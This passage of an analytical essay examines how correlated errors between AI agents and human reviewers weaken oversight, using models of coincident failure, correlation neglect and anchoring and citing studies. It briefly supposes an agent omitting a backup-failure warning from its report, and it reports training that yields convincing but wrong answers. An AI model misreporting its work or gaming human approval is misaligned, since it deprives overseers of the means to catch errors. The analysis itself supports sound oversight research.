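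Broomell and Budescu's model shows why people with the same evidence give such similar opinions. It treats each opinion as a weighted average of the available cues plus random error. If two people see the same cues and weight them the same way, their opinions differ only through random error. When the variance of that error is a quarter of the variance of the weighted average, the correlation between their opinions is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Asking the second person helps cancel random errors in reading the evidence, but it can't correct for misleading evidence.

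Panels of AI judges show the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate. The average phi between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

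The equivalent number of judges is a poor guide to which panel is most accurate, however, because it ignores how good the judges are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested six leading commercial models as judges of which of two AI responses was better. Adding five weaker open-weight models raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just three of the commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, reached 93.3%, although its equivalent number was only 1.4. An agent choosing whom to ask therefore needs to know how accurate people are as well as how much their errors overlap.

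### Counting the same evidence twice

So far we have assumed that the agent knows rho and weights the evidence accordingly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* examines what happens when a decision-maker treats overlapping evidence as independent, an error called correlation neglect. The paper cites experiments in which people make this error, including one with radiologists.

The framework concerns estimates of a quantity, such as how many hours a database migration will take, and measures loss by the squared error. A human and an AI system each average some cues from a common pool. The overlap coefficient, lambda, is the share of the AI system's cues that the human already has. If A is the AI system's estimate and H the human's, the new information in A is the innovation signal:

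(A − lambda·H)/(1 − lambda)

The subtraction removes the part of A that can be predicted from H, and the division puts the rest back on the original scale. Given the truth, the innovation signal is independent of H, so a human who combines it correctly with their own estimate does not count any evidence twice.

Precision is one divided by the variance of an error. Write tau0 for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, tauH for that of the human's evidence, tauA for that of the AI system's evidence, and T for the sum of the three. If the human treats H and A as independent, the expected loss is

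1/T + 2·lambda·tauA/T²

The first term is what the loss would be if the evidence were independent. The second is the added loss from overlap, which includes the loss from having less new information and the error from counting shared information twice.

Suppose tau0 = 1, tauH = 2, tauA = 1 and lambda = 0.8. These values would fit a human who has ten pieces of evidence and an AI system that has five, four of which the human also has.

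| How the human decides | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| From their own evidence alone | 0.333 |
| Pooling correctly | 0.327 |
| Pooling as if the evidence were independent | 0.350 |

The AI system's estimate contains some new information, so a human who knows how much their evidence overlaps gains a little from it. A human who ignores the overlap gives the four shared pieces of evidence too much weight and ends up with a worse estimate than without the AI system.

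The numbers stay the same if the roles are reversed, so that an agent has ten pieces of evidence and can ask a human who has five, four of them the same. If the agent would treat the answer as independent, it does better not to ask, even if asking takes no time or effort. If it pools correctly, the loss falls by only about 0.006, so even a quick, easy question may not be worthwhile. Asking the human for the one piece of evidence that the agent lacks would be more useful than asking for an overall estimate. It would reduce the loss to 1/3.2 = 0.3125, an improvement more than three times as large as that from correct pooling. An overall estimate averages the new piece with the four shared ones, and the agent can't fully separate them afterwards.

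Naive pooling always helps if less than half of the second party's evidence is shared. Above one half, it helps only if the second party's precision, tauA, exceeds (tau0 + tauH)(2·lambda − 1), which is 1.8 in the example. But once tauA passes about 2.07, relying on the second party alone is better than naive pooling. With 80% overlap, naive pooling therefore beats both parties only when tauA is between 1.8 and about 2.07. Correct pooling never does worse than either party alone in this model.

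The framework predicts that overlap stays roughly constant as AI systems improve. In the model, a better system draws more cues at random from the same pool, so the shared proportion hardly changes. This prediction depends on the pool staying the same. If an agent gains access to a company's internal messages, it can read what only the staff knew before, so they have less to add when it asks them. But a person who visits the company's warehouse may gain evidence the agent can't reach.

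### What agreement is worth

An agent may use a person's answer simply as confirmation: if the person agrees, the agent goes ahead. On a yes/no question, agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. With error rates eA and eH and joint error rate j, the probability that an agreed answer is right is

(1 − eA − eH + j)/(1 − eA − eH + 2j)

For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, this gives:

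| Phi | How often they agree | How often an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% |

As overlap grows, agreement becomes more common and less informative. Suppose an agent may delete a customer's records only when it is at least 90% sure that the customer asked for this. If it assumes independent errors, it will accept the person's agreement as enough, because it expects an agreed answer to be wrong only 6% of the time. At a phi of 0.4, the agreed answer is wrong 13% of the time, which is too often to meet the 90% requirement. When two equally accurate judges disagree and neither reports a confidence, each is right half the time, whatever phi is.

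Overlap matters even more when the event is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one means a 6.5% probability of disease, and flags from both raise it to 83% if their errors are independent. With a phi of 0.4 among both sick and healthy patients, two flags would mean a probability of only about 12%, so most double flags would be shared false alarms. An agent and an analyst who both judge a payment fraudulent could be misled in the same way.

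When the nine models in Kohli's panel all agreed, they were wrong far more often than independent judges would be. They gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy, about 68%, would be right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. The panel's majority vote was also less accurate than independent votes would predict, and Kohli attributes only 7% to 14% of that gap to some items being harder for everyone. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about an item, which may miss whatever makes an item hard for language models in particular. The annotators' majority view also served as the correct answer, so some of the panel's errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

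Treating correlated votes as separate evidence can also change the result of a comparison. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 items on which ten AI judges had each voted for one of two responses. For one type of task, a statistical test that counted all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, while a test that counted each item once found one in 52%. An agent that asks several people about the same log file makes the equivalent mistake if it counts each "yes" as a new reason to go ahead.

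## Why do humans and AI systems fail on the same cases, and how often?

An agent and a human who have never communicated can still make the same mistakes. Some cases are hard for anyone, and both may have relied on the same faulty document or learned the same misconception. Training a model on human approval can also increase the overlap, because it removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss.

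### Cases that are hard for everyone

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. To make critical software more reliable, several teams can each write the same program and have their versions vote on every output. The vote corrects a fault only if most of the other versions handle that input correctly. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out for NASA what happens when separately written versions fail on the same input.

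Their model gives each input x a difficulty, d(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Eckhardt and Lee call this function the intensity of coincident errors. Two versions chosen independently both fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if failures were independent over all inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice separately written programs fail together more often than this, even if no team has copied another. In the first section's example of harmful and safe actions, difficulty had a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, so the joint error rate was 0.02 instead of 0.01.

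Uneven difficulty can produce a large error correlation by itself. If two parties with 10% error rates have the same probability d of erring on each case, and their errors are otherwise independent, phi is the variance of d divided by 0.09. Phi reaches 0.4 if 22% of cases are hard and each party errs on 46% of those and none of the rest.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent,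 and eight failed together on two of those inputs. The programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

These programmers had similar training and used similar methods, so their errors may overlap more than those of an agent and a human would. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Treating the agent and the human as two such methods gives

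j = eA·eH + covariance of dA and dH across cases

where dA is a case's difficulty for the agent and dH its difficulty for the human. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case. The agent errs on 18% of one kind and 2% of the other. If the human's errors follow the same pattern, both are wrong in 1.64% of all cases. If the human finds the other kind hard, both are wrong in only 0.36%, which is less than the 1% that independence would give. The human's overall accuracy is 90% either way. When an agent's designer chooses whom to ask, it therefore helps to find someone who is good at the kinds of case that the agent finds hard.

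### Shared evidence, inputs and training

The software models assume that two versions fail independently on any given input. An agent and a human often break this assumption because they work from the same material. It matters whether that material is incomplete or misleading.

In a dataset from Shi and colleagues, human raters and AI models had to choose which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation the user had in mind. In one item, the preferred reply ends by asking about a movie the user had watched. Without the earlier conversation, the question looks out of place, and both models chose the other reply. The three human raters chose the preferred one, but reported only middling confidence.

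When the evidence that would settle a yes/no question is missing, the agent and the human are both close to guessing. If each is wrong half the time, independently, both are wrong in 25% of such cases. Misleading evidence causes more shared errors because it pushes both towards the same wrong answer. If a supplier's data sheet gives the wrong voltage for a part, an agent and a technician who both consult it might each be wrong 90% of the time. If those errors are otherwise independent, both are wrong in 81% of such cases. Both are also likely to be confident, so the agent may see no reason to ask.

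An agent can also create a misleading input itself. If it reports that a backup has finished but leaves out a warning that two files failed to copy, a human who reads only the report cannot notice the problem.

Learning from the same sources has a similar effect across many cases. Language models learn partly from the same textbooks, manuals and forum posts as the people an agent might ask. If a common tutorial recommends an insecure way to store passwords, a coding agent may propose it and a programmer who learned from the same tutorial may approve it. Two language models usually share more of their training with each other than with a person. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that phi was higher between their two models than between models and humans, although their data can't separate the effect of training from other causes.

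### Training on human approval

Many AI developers train language models on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. Raters mark an output down when they notice an error, so training makes such errors less likely, but an output with an error they miss gets as good a rating as a correct one.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and people catch 80 of those errors. Training then removes 72 of the 80 and none of the 20 that people miss. The table compares this with training that removes 72 errors regardless of whether people notice them.

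| | Before training | Removes only noticed errors | Removes errors regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| Errors people catch | 80 | 8 | 22.4 |
| Errors people miss | 20 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 29% | 80% |

Training on approval cuts the model's errors from 100 to 28 when it acts alone. But if a human reviews every action, 20 errors get through both before and after training. Review becomes less useful because the human, though no less skilled, catches 8 errors instead of 80. If the human wrongly rejects 10% of correct actions in both cases, phi, the correlation between the model's errors and the human's, rises from about 0.10 to 0.32.

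This changes when it is worth asking. The following thresholds ignore the burden of asking. Before the agent is trained on approval, asking for approval in every case is worthwhile if a missed error is at least 1.1 times as bad as a false objection. After that training, a missed error has to be about 12 times as bad, because the human catches 8 errors and wrongly blocks 97 correct actions. A team that measured the catch rate on an early version of its agent and then trained the agent on user ratings would greatly overestimate how much asking still helps.

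The example is simplified, because a model that learns to avoid one noticed error may also get better at related cases where people would have missed the error, which would make the effect smaller. The effect could also be larger, because training can reward new errors that look right. Wen and colleagues found this in a 2024 study of question answering and programming. After training on human feedback, their models were no better at the tasks, but people who had 3 to 10 minutes to check an answer accepted more wrong ones. The rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programs. The size of the effect may be different for someone who has an afternoon to review an agent's work.

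Other kinds of training don't have to rely on human judgement. A coding agent that learns from automatic tests can stop making errors that no reviewer would have spotted, although it will keep making the ones the tests miss. Even without training, human approval can determine which errors remain, for example when a developer fixes only the faults that users report. The remaining errors are the ones that these particular raters or users missed, so someone with different expertise, such as a security engineer, may still catch many of them.

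### How much humans and models overlap on safety judgements

Shi and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements for recent language models, with 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on eight datasets. The phi of 0.41 between the committees of three raters and the models is for all the test items together. A separate calculation for each dataset, using the published accuracies, shows how much the overlap varies.

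| Task (test items) | Humans right | Sonnet right | Phi | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply a user preferred (412) | 46.1% | 53.4% | 0.18 | 36% |
| Factual questions that need a search (240) | 80.4% | 81.2% | 0.33 | 53% |
| Reasoning puzzles (238) | 39.9% | 49.2% | 0.37 | 22% |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive (371) | 46.9% | 46.6% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Cultural knowledge (1,227) | 71.0% | 72.8% | 0.42 | 40% |
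| Whether a household robot should refuse (511) | 84.7% | 78.3% | 0.57 | 46% |

Phi is near zero and 0.1 in the two remaining datasets, but these have only 58 and 106 test items, too few for reliable estimates. One would expect the low phi for users' preferences if missing context left both parties close to guessing.

Some datasets are harder than others for both humans and Sonnet, which raises phi when all the items are combined, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. But this accounts for only about 18% of the excess joint error, and the other 82% arises within datasets. An agent's designer therefore couldn't remove most of the overlap by working out which broad types of task are hard. The overlap within a dataset could come from differences in difficulty between items or from any of the other causes.

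The catch rate does not follow phi closely. Human errors correlate most with Sonnet's on the robot tasks, but humans still catch 46% of its errors there because they are accurate. On the deception task they catch only 28%. That low rate matters because people most want a human check to work in cases such as when an agent may be deceiving its user.

An agent usually asks one person rather than a group. On cultural knowledge, single raters were right 60.2% of the time. Their phi with Sonnet was about 0.32, compared with 0.42 for groups, and their catch rate was 34%, compared with 40%. Individuals make more random errors, which lower the correlation without making them better at spotting the model's mistakes.

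Some of the difference between humans and models comes from how readily each objects. On robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the human committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that the committees accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that the committees refused, while the committees correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. The humans were more cautious, so they caught more unsafe tasks but also raised more false objections. On reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, Sonnet objected more readily. It wrongly called 31 reports deceptive that humans correctly judged honest, but it caught 4 deceptive reports that the humans missed.

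If the agent and the human differ only in how cautious they are, changing the agent's threshold might achieve part of what asking does. A household robot that refused slightly more tasks would make some of the same corrections without interrupting anyone. The published counts don't show how many corrections, because that depends on whether the agent's confidence separates the 48 unsafe tasks from safe ones.

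The choice of tasks also affects these figures. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate datasets and kept only those on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time. They dropped a test that involved finding hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8%. Models therefore make more errors on their suite than an agent would in routine work. Results from the suite don't show whether the rare errors of a very accurate agent overlap more or less with a human's.

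### What happened when raters had AI assistance

The same study compared raters who worked alone with raters helped by an AI model. In one setup, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, but didn't show how confident it was in them. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rater to check those and answer the rest.

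The committees' accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But their errors became more like those of the model that helped them, as the table shows for all 3,957 items. Phi is calculated from the published accuracies and catch rates.

| Raters | Compared with | Catch rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Sonnet | 36.7% | 0.39 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | Sonnet | 20.6% | 0.62 |
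| Alone | Gemini | 36.2% | 0.41 |
| With Gemini's help on subtasks | Gemini | 21.8% | 0.68 |

With assistance, the humans' errors correlated with the model's about as strongly as the two models' errors correlated with each other. On items that the model got right, the committees' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's. These gains offset the lost corrections, so overall accuracy did not reflect the change.

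Assisted raters caught fewer errors but also raised fewer false objections, so the lower catch rate is not always a net loss. If the committees judged Gemini's answers as accurately as they gave their own, unassisted committees would be more useful only if a missed error were at least 1.4 times as bad as a false objection. For Sonnet, unassisted committees would be more useful even if the two were equally bad. For an agent whose mistakes do serious harm and whose false alarms do little, both kinds of assistance would have made asking less valuable.

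These comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the assistance caused the change. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies between 23 July and 22 August 2026, and there is no record that they assigned participants at random. They also tested each method with only one model, so a difference between the methods could come from the difference between Sonnet and Gemini. They compared raters' answers with answers each model gave in a separate run, which may differ from the advice the raters saw. Still, anchoring would produce this pattern, and the catch rate dropped by a large and similar amount with both methods.

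Shi and colleagues also routed each item to either the human or the model, to recover the corrections that humans could still make. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pair. For each combination they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which biases the results in favour of routing. Routing still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and the model. It fell short because confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. A randomly chosen correct answer from Sonnet had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters.

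On the robot, deception and sabotage tasks, where corrections mattered most, three rules all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. One rule was based on how consistently each side answered, and the other two on the content of the question. On the other five datasets, all three missed only 3% to 4%. When a model gave the same wrong answer every time, the rule based on consistency gave no reason to turn to the human.

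### An earlier experiment with equally accurate partners

It can be hard to tell from a human-AI team's performance how often the two make the same mistakes. In their 2021 experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence before they decided.

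People alone were right on 82% of beer reviews, and the AI alone on 84%. People working with the AI were right on 89%. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy, relative to working alone, by 20.1% on logic questions but only 2.2% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the AI was right on items that people found hard. There were many such items among the beer reviews and logic questions, but few among the book reviews.

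The small gain on book reviews is weak evidence that the errors overlapped most there. Most people correctly judged most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong, so an agent that asked them would have had a high catch rate. Since people and the AI had similar accuracy, people must also have made about as many errors where the AI was right as the AI made where they were right. Those errors were probably scattered across the reviews rather than concentrated on a few hard ones. Participants also reported ignoring the AI most often on this task, so the gain may have been small because they made little use of its advice.

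### When the agent doesn't know how good the human is

In all of these experiments, the correct answers were known. In real work, an agent can often see how closely a human's answers match its own, but not how often either is right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) work out when a second opinion is guaranteed to help even though its quality is uncertain.

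In their model, a human receives a forecast from an AI system. The mathematics is the same if an agent receives a forecast from a human, so suppose that the agent's own best estimate of some quantity T is F and the human's estimate is H. The agent knows how much F and H vary, how they vary together and how F relates to T. It doesn't know how closely H follows T. Write delta for the lowest covariance between H and T that the agent considers possible, and gamma for the highest possible covariance between the errors in F and H, given the truth. The agent can put some positive weight on the human's estimate, and be certain of lowering its expected squared error, only if

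gamma < delta × Var(F given T)/Var(F)

If the agent can be sure that the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, gamma is zero or less, and any guaranteed positive link between H and T is enough. If the errors may be positively correlated, the human has to be more informative or the agent less precise.

The condition has a simpler form. The agent already knows the covariance between F and H, so the less closely the human follows the truth, the more of that covariance must come from shared errors. Substituting this relation into the inequality gives

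delta > Cov(F, H)

The agent must be certain that the human's answer, H, has a higher covariance with the truth, T, than with the agent's own estimate, F. Suppose T has a variance of 1, and the agent and the human each see T plus an error with a variance of 1. The true covariance between H and T is then 1. If the errors are independent, Cov(F, H) is 0.5, so the human's answer is safe to use as long as the agent is sure that Cov(T, H) is above 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that threshold rises to 0.9, and the agent's margin for uncertainty about the human falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

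This standard is demanding because it requires an improvement in every situation the agent considers possible. Byun and Wilder show that once the agent knows how good the human is, any information in the human's answer that the agent's own estimate lacks can help. An agent could also accept a small risk of doing slightly worse in exchange for a likely gain. But the result explains why frequent agreement is a poor basis for trusting a human's answer when there is no record of what turned out to be true.

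### What a correlation of 0.963 means

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors on two forecasting tasks. The first used 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that covers topics such as market prices and political violence, with 7,383 forecasts from experts. The correlation between the experts' errors and GPT-5's was 0.963. In the second, people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the size of each effect in 43 social science survey experiments, and the correlation between their errors was 0.216.

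Asking may still help despite the value of 0.963, because both errors are measured against the same outcome, and much of that outcome may have been impossible to predict. Suppose two people forecast the toss of a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. If both always say 50%, they have the same error on every toss, either 0.5 or -0.5, so their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. Now suppose each person's forecasts vary randomly and independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.01, so the correlation between the errors is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

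A correlation as high as the one on ForecastBench can therefore arise without any shared misjudgement. The condition in Byun and Wilder's theory avoids this problem because it uses the covariance given the truth, which would be zero for the coin forecasters. They don't report that covariance for ForecastBench, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the 0.963 is shared bad luck and how much is shared error.

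The accuracy figures are another reason not to treat 0.963 as a good estimate of how often an agent and an expert share mistakes. The mean squared error was 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for GPT-5's. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 at most. When the researchers told GPT-5 to be unreasonable and predict the opposite of what typical forecasters would, its error fell to 0.216. It is strange that the expert forecasts were much worse than uninformed guesses, and that a model improved by contradicting them. The questions may have been unusual, or the forecasts may have been mismatched with the recorded outcomes.

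The lower correlation for the survey experiments is easier to believe, because the two errors share less unpredictable variation there. They still share some, since each experiment measured its effect on a limited sample. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 43 experiments.

The researchers tried to make the models' errors more independent by changing the prompt. They told a model to predict the human error and correct for it, to reason differently from a human or from its own earlier answer, or to ignore the background information. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the error correlation negative, lowering it from 0.216 to −0.338. GPT-5-mini's own error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining its forecasts with the humans' became slightly more useful. The combination reduced the error of the calibrated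 human forecasts by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% under the ordinary prompt.

An agent's designer may not be able to measure the relationship between human and AI forecasts once and then rely on it, because the relationship can differ between topics. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the two forecasts on all topics except one, then applied them to the topic they had left out. For survey experiments on agenda setting, these weights did as well as weights fitted on the topic itself. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, they produced about six times the squared error.

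## What happens when the human sees the agent's proposal first?

An agent that asks for approval shows the human its answer before the human has worked one out. If the human relies on that answer, the two will share mistakes they would not have shared if they had judged separately. This may have happened to the assisted raters in Shi and colleagues' data, whose errors resembled those of the model that helped them. Experiments that compare people's judgements with and without a proposal give more direct evidence.

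### A model of adoption

Suppose that a human who sees a proposal adopts it with probability s, whatever its merits, and otherwise judges the case as they would have done alone. They can object only when they judge for themselves, so both kinds of objection become rarer by the same factor:

catch rate = (1 − s)·q0

false-objection rate = (1 − s)·r1

The human's error rate becomes s·eA + (1 − s)·eH, a weighted average of the agent's error rate and their own. If the agent is more accurate than the human, adopting its proposals makes the human more accurate, even though they catch fewer of the agent's errors. The table shows this for an agent that is right 90% of the time and a human who is right 75% of the time when working alone, with independent errors. The last column gives the value of asking for approval in every case, with the same losses as before (L = 100, K = 10 and c = 1).

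| s | Human right | Catch rate | False-objection rate | Phi | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.3 | 79.5% | 52.5% | 17.5% | 0.22 | 2.68 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 30% | 10% | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 88.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.85 | −0.48 |

At an s of 0.6, the human catches 30 of every 100 errors instead of 75, and asking is worth about a quarter of what it was. At 0.9, asking does more harm than good, because each question still takes as much of the human's time as before and the human hardly ever objects. Someone who tracked only the human's accuracy would miss this and think that adoption had helped.

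When the agent and human are equally accurate and the human adopts a share s of the agent's proposals, the human's accuracy stays the same, but the correlation between their errors rises from phi to s + (1 − s)·phi. If their errors would otherwise be independent, adopting 40% of proposals produces a correlation of 0.4. A correlation measured after people have seen the proposals may therefore come entirely from adoption.

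Adoption can also reduce the harm from asking, because the human blocks fewer correct actions. If missed errors and false objections are equally harmful (L = K = 100), asking the human in the table is worth −16 when they judge every case alone and −7 when s is 0.6.

Real people may adopt right proposals more often than wrong ones. If the human in the table adopted 60% of the right proposals and 20% of the wrong ones, they would still catch 60% of the agent's errors and would wrongly object to only 10% of its correct actions. With K at 10, asking would be worth 4.10, almost as much as without adoption. With K at 20, it would be worth 3.20, compared with 2.00 if they judged alone. Measuring adoption separately for right and wrong proposals is therefore important.

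### Three reasons to go along with a proposal

A human may adopt a proposal because of anchoring, inattention or justified trust. An anchored person examines the case, but their judgement shifts towards the proposal. For example, a surveyor who would have put a repair at £25,000 may settle on £38,000 after seeing an agent's estimate of £40,000. An inattentive person approves the proposal without examining the case. A person with justified trust has good reason to expect the agent to be right, perhaps because they have checked many similar proposals.

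Anchoring, trust in the agent's record and inattention can all produce the same value of s, but they lead to different behaviour when the agent gets worse. An anchored reviewer still looks at every case and will probably notice a glaring error. A reviewer who trusts the agent because of its record will start to check more closely, as long as they still check often enough to see that the record has changed. An inattentive reviewer won't notice that the agent has got worse.

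When an agent is reliable enough, a human can reasonably approve its proposals without checking them, but then asking catches no errors. Suppose an agent errs in one of every 1,000 commands, each error does 100 units of harm, and checking a command takes effort equivalent to 0.5 units. Even a perfect check would prevent only 0.1 units of harm per command on average, so the human is right to approve without looking, and the agent's question only interrupts them. A low catch rate may therefore mean that the agent asks about too many safe actions to make checking worthwhile, rather than that reviewers are careless.

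### People who see a wrong prediction

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when a model passes its uncertain cases to people. Each of 198 participants judged whether an animal was present in 80 photographs that the model had deferred, all taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Participants saw no message about the model for a quarter of the photographs. For the rest, they saw that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. The researchers picked the photographs so that the model was right on half of them.

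Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they knew only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that knowing about the deferral made people concentrate harder. But showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

The harm came from photographs that the model got wrong. When participants saw only the prediction, they were right on 41.9% of these, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. On photographs that the model got right, seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points, from about 66%.

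The adoption model fits both changes with a single s of about 0.16, so the larger loss doesn't have to mean that people relied more on wrong predictions than on right ones. Adopting a prediction changes accuracy only if it turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. People alone would have been right in about half of the cases where the prediction was wrong, and wrong in about a third of the cases where it was right. The model therefore predicts a loss of 8.1 points from wrong predictions and a gain of 5.4 from right ones, close to the 8.7 and 5.1 in the experiment. Bondi and colleagues give a similar explanation, that people already agreed with most of the right predictions and so had less room to move towards them.

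By these figures, showing the prediction would have raised overall accuracy if the model had been right on more than about 63% of the photographs. In the full test set, it was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred. A model's predictions are least reliable in the cases it defers, so showing them is most likely to mislead people in those cases.

The experiment doesn't show that anchoring was the cause. Participants had practised on ten photographs, nine of which the model got right, and nobody told them that it had deferred on all 80 of the others. Someone who saw a prediction with no warning therefore had reason to trust it. When participants saw the prediction and were also told that the model had deferred, their accuracy on the model's errors stayed at about 50%, so they seem to have discounted a prediction they knew to be doubtful. They also moved towards the model more when they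 were unsure of their own answer, which could be anchoring but would also be sensible. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same effects on every dataset or with every kind of user.

### What people do when the prediction is withheld

An AI system could hide its doubtful predictions to avoid misleading people, but people may then judge differently than they would with no AI involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so every case required three decisions.

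Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For six more patients, 125 clinicians saw an AI model's prediction for every cause, while 134 saw only some of the predictions and, for the rest, read that the model "defers to you". The researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The table covers only the decisions for which the prediction was, or would have been, withheld.

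| Condition | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatment given | Needed treatment missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Doubtful predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Nearly all of these predictions were wrong, so the first column is close to a catch rate. A fall from 62% to 50% corresponds to an s of about 0.2, not far from the value in the wildlife experiment. Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a needed treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unneeded one.

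The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a deferral did not indicate whether the disease was present. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent, or that the predictions still shown may have drawn their attention to the other causes. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may also have affected the results.

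The same problem could arise when an agent shows a partial answer. Suppose it lists two likely causes of a server failure and asks an engineer about a third. The engineer may give the third less thought than they would have without seeing the list. A catch rate measured on people working without an agent may then overestimate how many errors people catch after a handover.

### Experts who resist advice

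People can also give an AI system's predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether to follow it up. The researchers compared these answers with the pooled judgement of five specialists, so a mistake that a participant shared with the specialists would not be counted.

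The AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions closed 18.3% of the average gap between their probabilities and the model's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the model gave a finding a very low probability and reduced accuracy when the probability was intermediate. Seeing the clinical history, which the model had not used, reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the specialists by 4%.

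To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists revise their opinions. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

revised log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

Someone who combined the two correctly would have b and d equal to 1 and would count only the evidence that the AI's prediction adds to what they already know. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. In the best-fitting version of the formula, radiologists also show correlation neglect, meaning that they treat the prediction as independent of their own reading even though both come from the same X-ray.

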